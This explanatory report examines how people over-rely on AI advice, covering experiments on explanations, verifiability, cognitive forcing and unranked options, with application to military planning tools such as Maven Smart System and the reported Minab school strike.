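Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. But *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that higher stakes made no significant difference to how often people kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and the trend was towards deferring more. Extra effort can always reveal the mistake in a maze, but in tasks where it cannot, people with more to lose may rely more on the AI.

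People who took longer in that experiment kept their correct answers more often, but they also rejected more good advice. Since they chose how long to take, the result does not show that making people slow down would help.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, which fits both sets of results. For example, highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but a reader still has to judge the whole review. A path through a maze lets the reader check the answer directly.

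Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In five cases the explanations let people check the AI's advice, and in all five the combination did better. In the other 24, where the explanations did not allow checking, the combination did better in only three, and in those three it also did better without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Their standard is also strict, since an explanation can prevent some errors without making the combination better than the AI alone.

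A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let *a* be the chance that the tool's plan is good, *v* the effort of checking it and *k* the effort of making a new plan. Someone who checks first, and replans only if the check fails, spends on average

*v* + (1 − *a*)*k*

This is less than *k* whenever *v* is less than *a·k*. Suppose a new plan takes 20 minutes and the tool is right nine times in ten. If a check takes 5 minutes, the average total time is 7 minutes. If it takes 19 minutes, the average is 21, and the staff would save time by ignoring the tool.

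Accepting the plan unread takes no effort, but if the plan is bad, it leads to a loss *L*, measured in minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile when *L* exceeds *v*/(1 − *a*) + *k*, where *v* is the time a check takes, *a* is the share of plans that are good, and *k* is the time needed to replace a bad plan. With the five-minute check, that threshold is 70 minutes. If the tool improves to 99 good plans in 100, it rises to 520 minutes. This may partly explain why Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids.

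A failed military plan is far worse than spending 520 minutes on a check, so a commander should nearly always want the check. But the officer who has to do the checking would suffer little of the loss if the plan failed, since most of it would fall on other people. The calculation also assumes that a check always finds the fault, which is unrealistic for most plans.

### Checking the reasons for a route

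Suppose a tool recommends a route and explains that it "crosses the bridge at grid X, load limit 40 tonnes". An officer can look up the bridge and compare its limit with the weight of the heaviest vehicle in the column. If the column includes a 60-tonne tank, the officer can reject the route without examining any others.

The officer can't check "balances speed and risk" by looking something up. Testing it would mean timing several routes, estimating the danger on each and deciding how much delay to accept for a safer journey, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The next table lists these reasons and two more invented ones.

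| Stated reason | How to check it | What remains open if the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| "Crosses the bridge at grid X, load limit 40 tonnes" | Compare the engineers' records with the heaviest vehicle | Whether the bridge is still intact, and the rest of the route |
| "Needs 9,000 litres of fuel, and the unit has 12,000" | Ask the supply officer and recalculate | Detours, delays and losses on the way |
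| "20 minutes faster than the paved road" | Compare the times of the two routes | Routes that the tool did not show |
| "Balances speed and risk" | Repeat the whole comparison | Whether the commander would strike the same balance |

An officer learns more from a failed check than from a successful one. If a bridge can't carry the load, the route is ruled out, but if it can, the officer still has to check the route for every other hazard. Fok and Weld make a similar point about a maze with three exits. A path to one exit proves that people can reach it, but not that it is the nearest of the three. They expect showing the shortest path to every exit to help, although they have not tested this. Even then, readers would have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

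Software can check that kind of claim. After Dijkstra's algorithm has run, a second program can test every pair of neighbouring cells to see whether stepping from one to the other would give a lower total cost than the one recorded. If it never does, no route on that map has a lower total cost than the recommended one. Staff would then have to check only the map data and the weights, not the search.

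Precise reasons can also mislead. A language model can write "40 tonnes" about a bridge that nobody has surveyed, and the number may look more trustworthy than a vague description would. The tool also selects which facts to present, so an officer who confirms the load limit may feel that the whole plan has been checked and never ask about the mud beyond the bridge.

A military plan never comes with a complete proof, so the officer has to choose which assumptions to examine. A faithful explanation helps by showing which ones the AI's ranking depended on. For planning, then, Fok and Weld go too far when they argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision, though they are right that a reason that proves an answer is useful even if it played no part in producing it.

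Staff cannot check some claims in advance, such as how the enemy will react, and they cannot determine whether a plan is acceptable just by looking up facts.

### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models can give plausible reasons for wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

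Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the verification account, because a link lets the reader check an answer easily. For the bridge, the equivalent would be a link to the engineers' survey and its date. The link helps only if people open it, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely opened links.

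Participants also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, which happened for three of the 12 wrong answers. Because the contradictions arose naturally rather than being assigned at random, differences between the questions could account for some of the effect. A better language model would presumably contradict itself less often, so its remaining errors would be harder to notice.

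People who saw an explanation were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. On a military planning staff, this might mean that nobody asks about something important, such as fuel.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had no practical way to check a language model's answers. They divided high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and showed everyone eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

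In the table, the figures for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy rates and the even split between right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Arguments in favour | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
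| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning text made just as many correct judgements. The researchers also write that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, false trust was highest, at 47 per cent, among people who saw no explanation.

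The groups also differed little in how often they accepted wrong answers. The gap between no explanation and arguments in favour was five percentage points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 wrong answers in each group. The group shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, and that display deserves a larger trial. It is clearer that no display helped much, as the verification account predicts for readers who cannot check the answers. Even the best groups were right only 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

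### Confident advice and "I don't know"

AI advice may make officers less likely to realise that they do not know something, such as whether a bridge will hold, and so less likely to send someone to look. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice lowered the share of "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by about 18, and sharply raised people's confidence. Higher stakes reduced the rise in confidence somewhat but did not significantly change the other two effects.

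A tool could counter this by stating its own doubts, but language models are often overconfident when asked how sure they are, according to research that Palod and colleagues review. A figure such as "70 per cent confident" also doesn't show staff what to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an alternative, explaining how the evidence bears on the model's uncertainty instead of its verdict. Staff planning a route who read "uncertain because the last survey of the bridge predates the flood" would know what to find out.

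### How often people followed a wrong chatbot

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a newspaper opinion piece about AI in war, cites a study from the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. According to the piece, users followed a wrong assistant about three quarters of the time, and a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to it. Both figures have a basis in the original paper, but they are easy to misread.

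Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person answered seven trick questions, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Most could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions randomly made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in both cases.

Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and were given a wrong answer followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, which supports the "three quarters" figure. They overrode it and answered correctly in 19.7 per cent of cases, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1 per cent. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives 80 per cent, which matches the 79.8 per cent in the first experiment alone.

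These percentages leave out cases in which people did not open the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 53 per cent of the questions for which it had a wrong answer, so they consulted and followed wrong advice on about 42 per cent of those questions. Many would have made the same mistake without the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first.

Accuracy gives a better idea of the harm, which is serious but much smaller than "three quarters" suggests. People without a chatbot were right 45.8 per cent of the time. Those with access to one were right 71.0 per cent of the time on questions where it was right and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong. If the chatbot's wrong answers affected only the people who opened it, they lowered those people's accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). These people followed the chatbot in about 80 cases out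 of 100, so in roughly a third of those cases, the wrong answer replaced one that would have been right.

The study also provides little evidence about the effect of explanations, because the chatbot always gave a rationale. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group that saw only the answer.

People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, but attitudes to AI did not significantly predict such errors among the cadets and civilians in the aircraft study. In the third experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they were right raised the share of wrong advice they rejected to 42.3 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice. The experiment does not show how much payment and feedback each contributed, and military planning staff seldom get such feedback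 on their plans.

### What the 30-second limit changed

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had no limit. Those who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it, so time pressure did not make them follow it more often. With the limit, they followed correct advice less often (67.4 per cent against 80.3 per cent), perhaps because some ran out of time.

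The tripled odds come from an analysis of all three experiments that compared following wrong advice with overriding it and answering correctly. Under the limit, correct overrides fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2 per cent, while overrides that led to another wrong answer rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent. These shares imply that people followed wrong advice about 13 times for every correct override, compared with about four times without the limit. The ratio tripled mainly because there were fewer correct overrides. The estimated odds ratio of 3.19 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

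The time limit therefore hurt people's performance mostly after they had rejected the chatbot's answer and had to find their own. A planning staff has the same problem. Fok and Weld imagine two people who spot every error made by an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Using the AI raises one person's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent and the other's from 50 to 55 per cent. Spotting every error adds little if the checker has no good alternative, so a commander under time pressure needs a workable second plan as well as a warning about the first.

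Time pressure can also increase reliance on advice. In a pathology experiment with 28 participants, a measure of how far people moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). The increase was statistically significant but small. Moving towards advice is also an error only when the advice is worse than the person's own estimate.

### Which measures of an explanation are useful

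Developers often ask users whether an explanation was helpful, clear or convincing. These ratings poorly predict whether people will reject wrong advice. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 57 per cent of participants in the beer task found the AI useful when it showed only its answer and confidence. The share was 70 per cent when it also showed explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

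Ratings can also be misleading about what helps people judge advice. Palod and colleagues' participants found the reasoning texts and their summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, yet the full reasoning text tied for the most correct judgements. Kim and colleagues found that explanations and sources both raised ratings of how well the model justified its answer, but had opposite effects on reliance when the answer was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people performed best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. Those interfaces made people engage with the problem before or while using the advice.

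Users' confidence in their own decisions is somewhat more informative. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a 10-point rise in confidence went with 22 per cent higher odds of a correct answer. But average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, so a commander could not use it to detect a faulty tool.

The effort needed to check an explanation is a better guide, since people accepted fewer wrong exits in the large mazes when checking took less effort. That evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and nobody has shown that a checkability score predicts good decisions across different tasks. Developers therefore still have to measure reliance directly. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two rates for tasks in which people answer before seeing the advice. The first is how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and the second is how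 often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Unlike the aversion figures in the cadet study, these rates do not count agreement with the AI as rejection.

An evaluator who plants flawed plans in a trial could also plant false load limits, fuel figures and travel times in the stated reasons, then record how many of these errors officers find and how long each check takes. A persuasive reason does not protect officers against a bad plan if they do not have time to disprove it when it is false.

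## Showing options and evidence without a recommendation

If explanations seldom help people reject a bad recommendation, a developer could leave the recommendation out. The tool would offer a commander several plans, or evidence about plans the staff is already considering, without marking any of them as best. In the most favourable experiment, people who saw evidence for every possible answer agreed with a wrong AI 53 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who saw its recommendation. Two other experiments found no gain in accuracy, and people took longer to decide. The participants were members of the public judging house prices, incomes and word puzzles, so these results are only indirect evidence of how a military staff would choose a plan.

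### The argument for an option generator

In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) argue that armed forces should use AI to generate options but never let it offer only one. Their first premise is that people defer to machines. In a 1999 flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and others, participants with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while participants without one noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. In a small NASA study from 1992, three-quarters of the crews with an automated checklist shut down the engine it suggested, although the instruments showed worse damage to the other engine. A quarter of the crews with a paper checklist made the same mistake.

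French and Lindsay also cite the USS Vincennes, saying its crew believed a combat system that had misidentified the airliner. If Kahn and colleagues are right that the system identified the plane correctly, the case is poor support for this premise.

The second premise is that machines do not deserve such deference, because they can repeat the errors of the people who build and train them. The third is that people lose skills they stop using, including the ability to notice when a machine goes wrong. The US Navy brought back training in navigation by the stars partly for this reason. Finally, French and Lindsay worry that if a system offers one target and innocent people die, investigators could blame the operator, the programmer or the manufacturer, and perhaps nobody would answer for it.

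They conclude that a person must decide and that the software must always offer alternatives: "The moment AI offers just one option, it becomes the voice of authority." They expect that showing several options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, will counter tunnel vision and the false belief that only two choices exist.

The premises support keeping the decision with a person better than they support showing options without a recommendation. French and Lindsay did not test option lists, and a tool that ranks five plans follows the proposal's rule but still puts one plan first. The premise about lost skills counts against the proposal, because planners could also lose the skill of drawing up courses of action.

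### Evidence about the user's own plan

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses which option to examine and the software supplies evidence for and against it. Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely but doesn't show which is most likely. A doctor who opens one of them sees that the lesion's colour and location support it, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it.

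An officer could use such a tool to test his own plan for a river crossing. The software might show that the near bank is hidden from view but the far bank is too steep for trucks.

Miller describes a study of trainee anaesthetists which suggests that this kind of criticism is more valuable than a long neutral list. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions committed to an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

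Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when the person has time to explore. He concedes that it will probably take more mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence. Evaluative AI also does not help anyone decide how much each outcome matters, so a commander would still have to judge whether an objective is worth the expected casualties.

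### How an unranked list influences the choice

Nobody can follow a recommendation that the tool does not make, but an unranked list can still replace the staff's own search.

The list depends on what the software filtered out. Miller's doctor can still see the names of the four unlikely diagnoses, whereas a planning staff normally sees no trace of the plans a program discarded. A developer could summarize them, for example as "14 routes removed because they take over 100 minutes". This would reveal a bad filter, but not a route the program never considered.

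The order of the plans may matter too, since one has to come first. Miller warns that showing a probability for each option could fix people's attention on the most likely one, and putting a plan at the top of the screen might have the same effect. The experiments on evaluative AI described below did not compare different orders, so they don't measure this effect. A staff could easily check for it by giving each officer the same plans in a different order. If most officers prefer whichever plan they saw first, the order is influencing their choice.

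A more serious problem arises when all the plans share an assumption. In *Advancing clinical decision support using lessons from outside of healthcare*, Wu, Davis and Bell (2012) review research on decision support in defence, business and law, and warn that choices based on a single set of assumptions are not robust. Suppose each of five plans has a 70 per cent chance of working. If their failures are independent, all five fail about once in 400 times (0.3⁵). Now suppose all five need the same bridge, which has a 20 per cent chance of being down, and each plan works 87.5 per cent of the time if the bridge stands. Each plan still has a 70 per cent chance of working, but all five now fail about one time in five.

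Language models could make it more likely that the plans all rely on the same assumptions, because one model writes every plan from one description of the mission. Five plans with different names may differ only in wording. The COA-GPT evaluation did not measure this overlap, but evaluators could do so by removing one assumption at a time, such as that a bridge is usable, and counting how many plans would still work.

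### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Another approach keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing. Participants made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to get it.

The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the other cases, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another, an error that resembles a planning tool leaving something out.

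| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People without AI found the missed ingredient about half the time, although it was in plain view for everyone. When people received an AI suggestion immediately, they almost never found it. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of this loss but did not improve accuracy across all questions.

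On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement, they followed wrong suggestions 26 per cent of the time with the forcing designs and 30 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who do not. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a headquarters could not use the results to choose between them. The flight-planning experiment gives some reason to doubt the button, since pilots who requested a route early still chose the poor one.

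Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who read an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion were less likely to use its advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. Officers who have spent three hours on their own plan might be just as reluctant to give it up.

### Tests of evaluative AI

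Three experiments have compared evidence without a recommendation with an ordinary recommendation. Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, is a co-author of two of them.

| Experiment | Task | Effect on errors | Time with evidence only, against a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, 2024 | 302 people judged house prices | Less agreement with wrong predictions, slightly more disagreement with right ones | 18.1 against 17.9 minutes for the whole task |
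| Kornowicz, 2024 | 375 people estimated incomes | No significant difference in accuracy | 52 against 41 seconds per estimate |
| Benk and Miller, 2026 | 290 people solved word puzzles | No significant difference in accuracy | 48.5 against 28.9 seconds per puzzle |

Le and colleagues asked people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw its prediction with the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The software measured evidence with a formula:

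weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) ÷ *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

Here *h* is a possible answer and *x* is a fact, such as the age of the house. The weight is positive if the fact is more likely when the answer is true than when it is false. The program adds the weights of all the facts, which is correct only if the facts are independent.

Military intelligence reports are often not independent of each other. Suppose a report of engine noise is three times as likely if the enemy holds a bridge as if he does not. Starting from even odds, one report raises the probability that he holds it to 75 per cent, and two independent reports raise it to 90 per cent. If both reports come from the same sentry, the correct figure is still 75 per cent, but a program that treats them as independent would show 90 per cent and overstate the evidence.

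Without the recommendation, agreement with wrong predictions fell from 74 to 53 per cent, but disagreement with right predictions rose from 18 to 24 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on the tool's accuracy. At the same rates, once the AI is right more than about 76 per cent of the time, removing the recommendation makes people reject more additional right predictions than wrong ones. For a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time, leaving out the recommendation would be worthwhile only if following a bad plan did at least ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. In war the difference will often be that large, and a staff that rejects one good plan may also find another, which was impossible in the house-price task.

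The software's selection of evidence can also mislead people, even without a recommendation. For one expensive house, every fact shown favoured a medium price, and some counted strongly against a high one. Every participant in a follow-up experiment who saw this evidence wrongly chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found less support for this approach. Participants judged from 20 personal characteristics whether someone earned more than the median income. Those given evidence for and against, without a recommendation, had to click to see it, and only 63 per cent opened it every time. Their estimates were on average the least accurate of the five groups, though the differences could be due to chance. When explaining their decisions, they mentioned only 1.6 of the person's characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among people without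 AI. Participants wrote these explanations afterwards, but they suggest that evidence can replace a person's own search much as a recommendation does.

The most recent test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), examined how much evidence people required before deciding. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. People without AI were reluctant to say yes. A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 on *c*, the measure of people's readiness to agree used in the vehicle experiments. A recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

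Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because accuracy stayed the same while the kind of error changed. But unaided participants were so reluctant to say yes that the lower threshold was closer to neutral, so the shift was not clearly harmful. The difference between showing evidence alone and showing a recommendation alone is also small enough to be due to chance.

Giving people a recommendation and letting them explore alternatives lowered the threshold by 0.21, about as much as giving the recommendation alone. In planning software, a "show other plans" button beside a recommended plan may therefore do little to reduce the recommendation's influence.

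### Three routes, shown in two ways

In this invented example, a supply column has 100 minutes to reach a village. The software finds three routes and first shows them as a ranked list:

1. **Forest track.** The fastest route, at 50 minutes, with tree cover for most of the way.
2. **River road.** A paved route that takes 65 minutes but is partly exposed.
3. **Ridge road.** A paved and hidden route, but the slowest at 90 minutes.

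An officer can check the times and disagree with the ranking. If he values a firm surface more than speed, he may move the river road to the top. But the list gives him no particular reason to ask about rain.

The software then shows the same routes in alphabetical order, without a recommendation.

| Route | Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumptions | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest track | 50 minutes, 40 of them under trees | Three kilometres of soft ground | Dry soil, from a 12-hour-old forecast; Mill Bridge holds 40 tonnes | Rain bogs down the first truck, which blocks the track |
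| Ridge road | Paved and out of sight | Takes 90 of the 100 minutes | No stops; Mill Bridge holds 40 tonnes | Anything delays the column by more than 10 minutes |
| River road | 65 minutes on a paved surface | 15 minutes in view of the far bank | No enemy there, from a drone flight six hours ago; Mill Bridge holds 40 tonnes | The enemy has since occupied the far bank |

The officer can now see that the fastest route depends on an old forecast and that all three routes depend on one bridge. He could call the engineers to check the bridge before comparing the routes, because if it can't be crossed, all three are impassable. He still cannot see a ford upstream that the software overlooked or a minefield missing from its data.

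The wording also affects how the routes compare. The forest track is under trees for 80 per cent of the journey and the river road is out of sight for 77 per cent, which makes them seem about equal. In minutes, the column is exposed for 10 on the track and 15 on the road, which is 50 per cent longer. Both descriptions are accurate. Listing the routes alphabetically also happens to put the forest track first.

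Most of what the officer gains comes from the columns on assumptions and failures, which a ranked list could also include. A fair experiment would show two groups of planners the same table, add a recommended route for only one group, and count how many planners in each group asked about the bridge.

### The case for a recommendation

People who favor a recommendation can reply that a staff short of time needs less to read. At 20 seconds per cell, the 12 cells of text in the evidence table take four minutes to read, and a table of ten routes would take over 13. In the Air Force trials, some tools produced hundreds of options for each problem. Wu and colleagues use "glare of war", the opposite of the fog of war, to describe commanders having so much information that they cannot use it.

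Wu and colleagues also cite research on software for doctors that associated success with giving recommendations rather than assessments. This favours recommendations, but it does not show how the doctors handled bad ones. People may also prefer to receive recommendations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision makers may like the ease of a recommendation. Miller, however, reports that all but three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred a friend who tests their ideas to one who tells them what to do. That choice was hypothetical, and they made it without a task to complete or a deadline to meet.

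French and Lindsay respond that speed may decide a fight between aircraft, but in a city, where many levels of command act at once, a bad decision made quickly can be worse than a delayed one. Their ban on single options still goes too far for some emergencies. The Center for Army Lessons Learned advises that when time is extremely short, a commander can direct the staff to develop only one course of action. The staff is then working on an idea chosen by the commander rather than a machine. The software could use the little time available to look for what would make that plan fail, which is close to what Miller proposes.

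A staff with hours to plan can sketch its own plans before opening the tool's list. If there are only minutes, the commander could at least set the criteria and their weights before seeing any plans, as Army doctrine already requires for the criteria. None of these experiments tested whether this step protects people from a bad recommendation, but it takes little time and makes it harder to choose criteria later that favor the plan at the top of the list.

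## Maven Smart System and Agent Network in use

None of those experiments involved a real operation, but American commands already plan with software that suggests options. Every US combatant command (a headquarters responsible for one region or one type of operation) uses Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The United States relied on it in the 2026 war against Iran. On the war's first day, American missiles hit a school in Minab. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told reporters that some staff had relied too much on Maven. The public evidence does not show whether automation bias helped cause the strike.

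### From a detection to a strike option

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google left the project the next year after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents to describe the resulting software.

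Maven combines many data feeds on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video for possible targets and put a yellow box round each, and analysts review the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft and weapons in the area, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches its effects in the same program.

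Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes this as going from a target to a "course of action". The task is closer to choosing weapons, as in the Air Force's DASH-2 trial, than to planning for a brigade. If the target is mislabeled, every option shares the error, so comparing their strike times and fuel figures can't reveal it. CSIS doesn't mention any display showing how old or certain the intelligence behind a target is, though the classified system may have one.

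Language models help with earlier steps. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the Pentagon's mapping agency, says they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far. In 2026, after a dispute over limits on Claude's use for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. If another model replaces Claude, it will probably make different mistakes, and staff who have learned when to doubt Claude will have to learn when to doubt the new model.

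In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Some of the reduction in staff must come from removing drudgery. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, says people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

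Taken literally, the figures mean that 2,000 people spent all but 3 per cent of their time collecting data, which leaves enough other work for 60 people full-time. Removing all the data collection would therefore explain a cut to 60 people, but not to 20. The rest of the cut would have to come from faster analysis, less analysis, or software doing the analysis, and the figures are too imprecise to show which. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it does not measure either.

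### The March memo and the war against Iran

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo making Maven a program of record, an approved programme with a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. He argued that this would give Maven stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The memo also moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office within 30 days. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, for the 2027 fiscal year.

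The war had begun nine days before the memo. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but staffs draw up target lists in advance, so the rate doesn't show how much time anyone had for review.

People involved in the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike told Bloomberg that preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes judging how well they serve the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. They said that before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). These figures don't show how long an officer spent on any one target, or whether later reviewers made up for the time cut from this step.

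Stanley wants the software to spread further. He told a conference in September that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The article doesn't give an error rate for those marks. It also reports that the war revealed a need for a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Staffs need that picture to judge whether a plan is feasible, so target finding had improved faster than at least one basic planning input.

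### What is known about the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that Drop Site News journalists interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children.

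President Trump at first blamed Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) states that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, which overstates an internal finding. The government had still not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

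The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls separated the school from the compound and the two had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. People briefed on the investigation told the New York Times in March that Centcom had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. At least one American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

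A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission's report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*), and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body behind it. The table separates the findings from the press reports and the open questions.

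| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Preliminary Pentagon finding, unpublished but confirmed by NPR |
| The US did not do enough to verify the target | Published report of the UN mission |
| Centcom used outdated data | Unnamed people briefed on or involved in the Pentagon's investigation |
| Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |
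| Maven nominated the school as a target | Unknown |
| Someone who reviewed the school deferred to Maven | Unknown |

According to the Los Angeles Times, the school site entered Maven along with other potential targets, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". This suggests that Maven did not discover the site in new imagery, but leaves open whether the software or an officer recommended it for the first day.

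Gupta relays earlier Washington Post reporting that Maven suggested targets and ranked them by importance during the war. (Press reports also describe Israel's Gospel and Lavender as target-nomination tools.) But a former senior defence official cautioned the Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on American lists for years. These accounts are compatible, since the site could have come from an old list and Maven could have moved it to the front of the queue, where it had to pass review before the war began.

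The officials' one specific detail about deference to Maven was that some Centcom staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. If an officer skipped the satellite images because Maven had raised no warning, that was an omission error. But the published account refers only to "some personnel" and does not connect the expectation to anyone who reviewed the school.

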